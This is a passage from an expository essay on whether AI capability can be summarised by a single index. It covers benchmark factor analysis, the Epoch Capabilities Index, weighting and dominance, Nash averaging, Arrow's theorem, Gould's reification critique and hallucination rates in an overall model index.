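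However, similarity between tests can't be the whole explanation. When Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank the models, the median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for tests in different categories.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's percentages are weaker evidence than their successful predictions, which used the full range of tests. PCA needs a complete table of scores, and few models have taken the same tests. Their table of 42 models covered only four tests, and their table of 13 tests covered only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so a large first component is unsurprising.

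### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a scale on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. Old models fail the newest tests completely and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest, so no single test can compare old models with new ones. Ho and colleagues linked 38 tests through the models that had taken several of them, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 tests according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

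The index gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of its tests have the same difficulty, 145.4, so GPT-5 is 4.6 points above both. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.08 gives 0.37, which the formula converts to an expected score of 59%. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, so the same calculation gives 0.97 and an expected score of 72%.

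Epoch AI has to infer a system's capability from its scores. Suppose a new system scores 59% on WeirdML but only 25% on ARC-AGI. The first score suggests a capability of 150 and the second about 140. If the two tests keep their published difficulties and slopes, a least-squares fit, the method Ho and colleagues used, gives a capability of about 142. The predicted scores are then 43% on WeirdML, which is 16 points too low, and 32% on ARC-AGI, which is 7 points too high.

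Such conflicts are usually moderate. On tests with more than 40 scores, the single capability number explained about 81% of the variance on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the logarithm of how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what an AI system can do, but they chose it for simplicity, to see whether it would be useful.

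Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might have a mathematics ECI of 160, meaning that it does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. The chess engine Stockfish would have no ECI, because a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get one.

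### What a second dimension captures

Epoch AI also found a weaker second component in its PCA, though it was only borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they are good at office tasks and operating a computer but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

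Ho and colleagues saw something similar in the errors of their one-number model. Claude models scored higher than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

Claude models also take four of the top five places on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second dimension, which separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web research by agents. Agent tasks fall on Claude's side in Epoch AI's analysis but partly on the opposite side in this one. Claude models stand out in both studies, but the abilities that distinguish them are less consistent.

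Epoch AI asks why the first dimension is so strong. In what it calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives success on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar correlations. Claude's profile is slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and Claude did not automatically become exceptional at mathematics.

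Training a model on one skill and testing it on others shows whether the skills are separate abilities better than correlations between scores do. Learning Go left the LoGos model's scores in mathematics and science almost unchanged, so Go was a separate ability for that model. One game is not enough to show whether the same is true of skills such as coding and reasoning.

There is also evidence for a single dimension. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how two mathematics tests ranked the same models. The rankings differed at first, but became much more alike once each model had practised on the test it was about to take. Some of what looks like specialisation may therefore be familiarity with a test's format, and the scores of equally prepared models might look more one-dimensional.

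### Size, time and shared training

A common factor can also appear because some models in the sample are much larger or newer than others. Suppose developers train two unrelated skills separately, and larger models are better at both. If size accounts for four-fifths of the variance in each skill, the two will correlate at 0.8, but among models of the same size the correlation will be zero.

Krakauer tested part of this explanation. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of his five tests. After he removed the trend over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored well for their release date on one test still tended to do so on the others, so progress over time can't explain the whole factor. But the sample had only 19 models, and removing the trend doesn't remove differences in size between models released together.

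Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and had no dominant factor acting as a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

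Model size was less strongly related to the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data. The number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network, correlated with it at 0.54, which corresponds to about 29% of the variance. But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model can be trained on a lot of data.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. This resembles Thomson's explanation, with shared training material in place of shared mental processes. Researchers can use a correlation between scores to predict a missing one whatever causes it, but the cause matters a great deal if they want to conclude that the models have a general faculty.

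Krakauer also suggests that the common factor weakened after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four later ones. Four models are too few to show a decline, because even unrelated scores would often produce a first component that explains about 64% of the variance in a sample that small.

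### Adding a chess engine to the sample

All the studies in the table sampled language models, so their results apply only to language models, not to AI systems in general. Including a few specialized systems would change the correlations between tests. Suppose 100 general models take a chess test and a translation test, with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10 on each, and the scores correlate at 0.80. Adding one chess engine that scores 100 on chess and 0 on translation lowers the correlation to 0.44, although the general models' scores stay the same. Adding 20 such engines instead lowers it to −0.65, and the main factor then contrasts chess with translation.

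Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on others, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Two larger versions of the sample gave very similar results. This suggests that duplicates of ordinary language models had little effect on the findings, but it doesn't show what effect duplicates of a specialist model would have.

Dependence on the sample is a particular problem for the definition of AGI that Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose in *Defining intelligence*. They describe AGI as a reflection of the variance that AI systems' performances share. Generality in this sense can exist at any level of ability, as it does in people, and researchers can measure it with established methods. But adding or removing other systems could make AGI appear or disappear even if no individual system changed. The difficulty-based measure described earlier can assess a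 single agent without a population, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on that agent needs.

Like Chollet, Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from skill that comes from preparation, and they think most AI results show achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. A strong general factor doesn't rule this out, since thorough preparation for every test would also produce one.

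### A strong factor without flexible systems

Even within a fixed population, a strong common factor doesn't show that any system is flexible. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a coding test and 10, 5 and 0 on a planning test. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is good at coding and very poor at planning. Factor analysis doesn't reveal this gap because it first subtracts each test's mean.

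An ability that every model lacks does not show up in the results. If every model in a sample scored zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores would not vary, and researchers would have to leave that test out of the analysis. Scores on the remaining tests could then fall on one dimension even though all the models shared a serious gap.

A model can also have a weakness that the other models don't share and that its score on the general factor doesn't show. Hernández-Orallo notes that a high g score doesn't show whether a person systematically fails one kind of task. If the tasks in the earlier five-task example had equal loadings and the same spread of scores, the even and uneven agents would get the same factor score, just as they have the same mean.

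Predicting scores from a few tests has the same weakness, because it relies on new models resembling earlier ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept this limit and recommend their method for deciding which tests to run first. They say that a test with a predictable score can still be worth running because it may show where a model fails.

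## What is lost when scores are combined into one number

A single number can predict most of a model's test scores and still be a poor basis for choosing between two systems. An index that averages scores has to give each test a weight, and the choice of weights can change which system ranks higher.

### Weights and dominance

In the five-task example, the specialist scores 1.00 on Task 1 and 0.10 on the other four tasks, and the even agent scores 0.50 on all five. If Task 1 has weight w and the other tasks share the remaining weight, the specialist's weighted mean is 0.10 + 0.90w, and the even agent's is 0.50 for any w.

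| Weight of Task 1 | Specialist | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 44.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The specialist leads once Task 1 counts for more than four-ninths of the total. A chess club and a translation agency could reasonably choose weights on opposite sides of that threshold. Equal weights are no more neutral, because choosing them means deciding that Task 1 is worth 20%.

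Two agents can be compared without choosing weights if one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The dominant agent has the higher weighted mean under every set of positive weights. If each agent is better at some task, either can be ranked first by putting nearly all the weight on a task where it is better. All positive weightings therefore agree on which agent is better only when one dominates. Checking for dominance also doesn't require deciding whether 0.50 at chess is worth as much as 0.50 at translation, because it compares scores only within each task.

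Dominance produces a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. None of the three agents in the example dominates another, and neither Stockfish nor a general AI model dominates the other. But GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the published AGI Scores, with higher scores in seven domains and equal scores in the other three. That ranking doesn't depend on giving the ten domains equal weight.

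Dominance becomes rarer as the number of tasks grows. If two agents are equally likely to win each task and the results are independent, one will dominate the other about 6% of the time with five tasks, but only about once in 500,000 times with 20. Positive correlations between tasks make dominance more common. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other when the tasks include every computable environment. For any two agents that ever act differently, there is an environment that rewards one of them forever after their first difference and gives the other nothing.

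Testers can rank more pairs of agents if they agree on limits for the weights, even if they don't agree on exact values. If no task may count for more than 40%, the even agent beats the specialist under every permitted weighting, but the order of the even and uneven agents still depends on the weights chosen.

### Near-copies of a test

Adding a near-copy of a test raises the specialist's mean, just as splitting chess into three tasks did earlier. Suppose three agents take a chess test and a translation test, and the tester then adds a second chess test on which each agent gets the same score as on the first.

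| Agent | Chess | Translation | Mean, one chess test | Mean, two chess tests | Nash average, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

By the ordinary mean, C moves from last place to second.

The last column shows Nash averaging, a remedy from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) that sets the weights through a game. One player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the expected score, and an opponent chooses a mix of tests to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their mix, and the opponent's mix supplies the weights. Here they are about 42% for chess and 58% for translation. A second chess test gives the opponent no new way to lower the score, so the two chess tests share the 42% and the agents' scores stay the same.

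Testers could then include every test they have without checking for overlap. *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a later method that also allows this, notes that the problem now matters for language models too, since they must respond to a wide variety of prompts.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents, including a human reference, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the Atari collection favoured games that suited the programs of the time, and that the programs had probably not surpassed human performance. The tie is weak evidence, because Nash averaging always gives the same score to every agent in the equilibrium mix. Agent57 later beat the human reference on every game in the usual set, so no weighting of those games can put the human ahead.

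Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several limits of Nash averaging. The weights depend on which agents are in the data, so the method treats two tests as copies if the current agents do equally well on both, even if a future agent would not. Small changes in the results can also shift the equilibrium abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny change moves the leading agent's weight from half of the total to all of it. Users also lose control of the weights, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method gives them no way to make an important task count for more. It also notes that the method may assess agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available.

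Its protection against copies can also fail when the game has several equilibria. In that case, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the most even weights. In the five-task example, the weights are equal and the specialist scores 0.28. If the tester adds a copy of Task 1, the two copies together get about 28% of the weight, up from 20% for Task 1 alone, and the specialist's score rises to 0.35. The ordinary mean would have risen to 0.40.

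### Rankings as votes

Sometimes the results do not fit any single ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two versions of AlphaGo and a third Go program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo beat the other in 70% of games, the other beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60% of games. Elo, the standard rating system in chess and Go, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Tests can disagree about models in the same circular way. A tester who does not trust score points to mean the same on different tests might use only each test's ranking of the models, and combine the rankings as if the tests were voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this problem for real voters. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls "startling", applies whenever there are at least three candidates. For AI tests, it implies that no method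 can turn every possible combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If every test ranks model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests rank those two, not on where other models come.
- No single test always determines the result.

Methods that count wins usually break the second condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tests.

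| Number of tests | Order of three models | Order after adding Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

A model gets one win for each model it beats on each test. When only the first three models are compared, Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. With Model 4 included, Model 2 has 19 wins and Model 1 has 16. Adding Model 4 breaks the tie, even though it loses to Model 2 on every test and the order of the first three models stays the same on each one.

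Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because averages use the sizes of the gaps between models as well as their order. But the tester must still choose weights by deciding how many points on one test are worth a point on another.

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily average-based rankings change. They imagined replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that test, so it affects the average in the same way as lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that altered the overall ranking most. They also measured diversity, or how much the order of the models differs between tests, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones.

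| Collection of tests | Diversity | Pairs of models that switch order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

GLUE and SuperGLUE contain fairly similar language tests, while OpenLLM mixes common sense, mathematics and science. Across seven collections that rank models by average score, Zhang and Hardt found that the diversity of the tests correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that could switch order and at 0.77 with the largest change in a model's rank. For eleven collections that rank models by wins, they added weaker models and measured how far the leaders changed places. The corresponding correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

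These are worst cases, and most of the weight changes they allow go beyond any reasonable disagreement. The comparison also included artificial collections with identical or random tests, extreme cases that can strengthen a correlation. But even when every OpenLLM test kept at least half its weight, 13% of pairs could still switch order and one model could move across 45% of the table. This is a serious problem for measuring flexibility, which requires diverse tests.

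In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examine when the difficulty of combining scores disappears. They compare models by qualities such as accuracy, speed and answer length. On a logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. A majority vote across these three qualities therefore produces a cycle with no overall winner. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but they were searching for them, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary comparison fails.

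Under some conditions, a majority vote always gives a consistent ranking. One is that the models can be arranged in a single order so that, for each quality, performance falls with distance from the best model on either side. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and qualities. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible pattern of results, and real results are often more orderly.

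*Intelligence via ultrafilters* applies voting theory to universal intelligence by treating environments as voters. With infinitely many environments, a rule can meet Arrow's conditions without one environment determining the whole ranking. But such a rule ignores the results from any finite set of environments, so no test that anyone could finish would affect the ranking.

### Treating a score as a thing

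The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected to using a single number even to describe human intelligence. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he argued that the main error was reification, treating an abstract concept as a physical thing. Researchers had found a common factor in test scores, named it general intelligence, and then treated it as something in the brain that each person has in a certain amount.

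Gould also argued that the general factor depends on a choice of mathematical description. Suppose two mathematics tests load 0.80 on a general factor and 0.40 on a second factor, while two reading tests load 0.80 and −0.40. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the mathematics tests loadings of about 0.85 and 0.28, and the reading tests 0.28 and 0.85. A mathematics factor and a reading factor have now replaced the general factor. Both descriptions predict the same correlations, 0.80 within each pair and 0.48 between pairs.

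The psychologist John Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, replies that factor analysts do not regard factors as physical things, and that any who do are mistaken. He compares factors to gravity and mass, abstractions that help explain events. Later research can test the hypothesis that a factor causes something. Carroll also denies that factor analysis reduces intelligence to one dimension, since his own studies found a great many dimensions.

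Carroll's reply is enough to defend using a factor for prediction. In the example, mathematics scores still predict reading scores after the rotation, because the rotation does not change the correlation of 0.48 between them. Gould's warning applies when someone treats a model's index score as an amount of intelligence inside the model that will carry over to any task.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects more broadly in an essay on superhuman AI, arguing that "there is no ladder of intelligence", only many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than people at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The New Atlantis calls the belief he is attacking "false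 reification", which is close to Gould's complaint.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but rejects his conclusion. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the author because they are better at each of those skills. This argument from dominance is correct, since a player who is better at every skill ranks higher however the skills are weighted. Kelly's examples show only that some minds cannot be ranked without choosing weights.

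A reader of the reply objected that the skills a centre fielder needs are well known, while those that make up intelligence are not. Dominance doesn't require weights, but it does require a list of tasks. A machine that beat people at every task on the list would no longer dominate them if somebody added a task at which people were better.

Kelly also predicts that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do, because a general design always performs worse than specialised ones. The lead of Stockfish, a specialised chess program, is consistent with that reasoning, but the LoGos model learned Go with almost no loss of ability in mathematics or science. Whether one system can eventually surpass people at every task is an empirical question that can't be settled by counting the dimensions of intelligence.

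### The case for a single index

A single number is useful because hardly anyone can compare the 4,000 scores that 100 models get on 40 tests. It can also predict missing results, as it does for language models. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, similarly say that human intelligence tests give consistent results and predict performance in many mentally demanding tasks. An index such as Epoch AI's can also track progress after the original tests have become too easy.

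The choice of tests matters less when their results agree. Suppose two firms each build an index from five equally weighted tests, with no test in common. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.7, the two indices correlate at about 0.92, so either would serve for most purposes. If the tests correlate at only 0.2, the correlation between the indices falls to 0.56. But even an excellent index can hide a difference that matters greatly to a particular user.

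### Models that guess when they do not know

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a widely used overall index. Version 5.0 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. One of the tests, AA-Omniscience, consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) explains that counting only correct answers encourages models to attempt every question. The firm therefore also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly.

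Two models near the top of the overall index in late 2026 had very different hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first in late October. The firm reported a rate of 59% at maximum effort for GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second in November. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but scored nine points below Carbon on the index.

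If Carbon and Astra each answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, Astra would get about 24 wrong and decline to answer 16, while Carbon would get about four wrong and decline to answer 36. That difference could matter more to somebody checking drug doses than anything else on the index.

In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, avoiding wrong guesses has a weight of 5%, so a gap of 48 percentage points between two models on this measure changes the index by only 2.4 points. The lower-scoring model could make up the difference by scoring 16 points higher on a coding test with a weight of 15%. This weighting may suit a programmer who can run the code and see whether it works.

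The hallucination rate also leaves out information. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% gives about six wrong answers per 100 questions, only slightly more than a model that answers 50% correctly and has a rate of 11%. A user needs both accuracy and the hallucination rate to know how often a model will be wrong.

### Whether two axes avoid the problem

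Rating performance and flexibility separately avoids having to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. But each rating still summarizes many scores, so someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. The choice of summaries can change which agents appear to dominate the others, as the five-task example shows.

| Performance axis | Flexibility axis | Specialist | Even agent | Uneven agent | Result |
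|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Geometric mean ÷ arithmetic mean | 0.28, 0.57 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.00 | Even agent dominates both others |
| Best score | Tasks at 0.4 or above | 1.00, 1 | 0.50, 5 | 0.95, 3 | No agent dominates |
| Best score | Tasks at 0.6 or above | 1.00, 1 | 0.50, 0 | 0.95, 3 | Both others dominate the even agent |

All three pairs of axes are reasonable ways to measure performance and flexibility. The even agent is better than both others on the first pair, impossible to rank against them on the second, and worse than both on the third. No agent dominates another on the full task scores, so the first and third pairs each create a ranking that the results do not support.

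Two axes show one important trade-off that a single number hides, but the tasks within each axis still have to be weighted. Separate scores for ten cognitive faculties or 18 demand scales would show more trade-offs, but each score would still combine several tasks. If testers publish the task scores alongside the summary, readers can apply their own weights.
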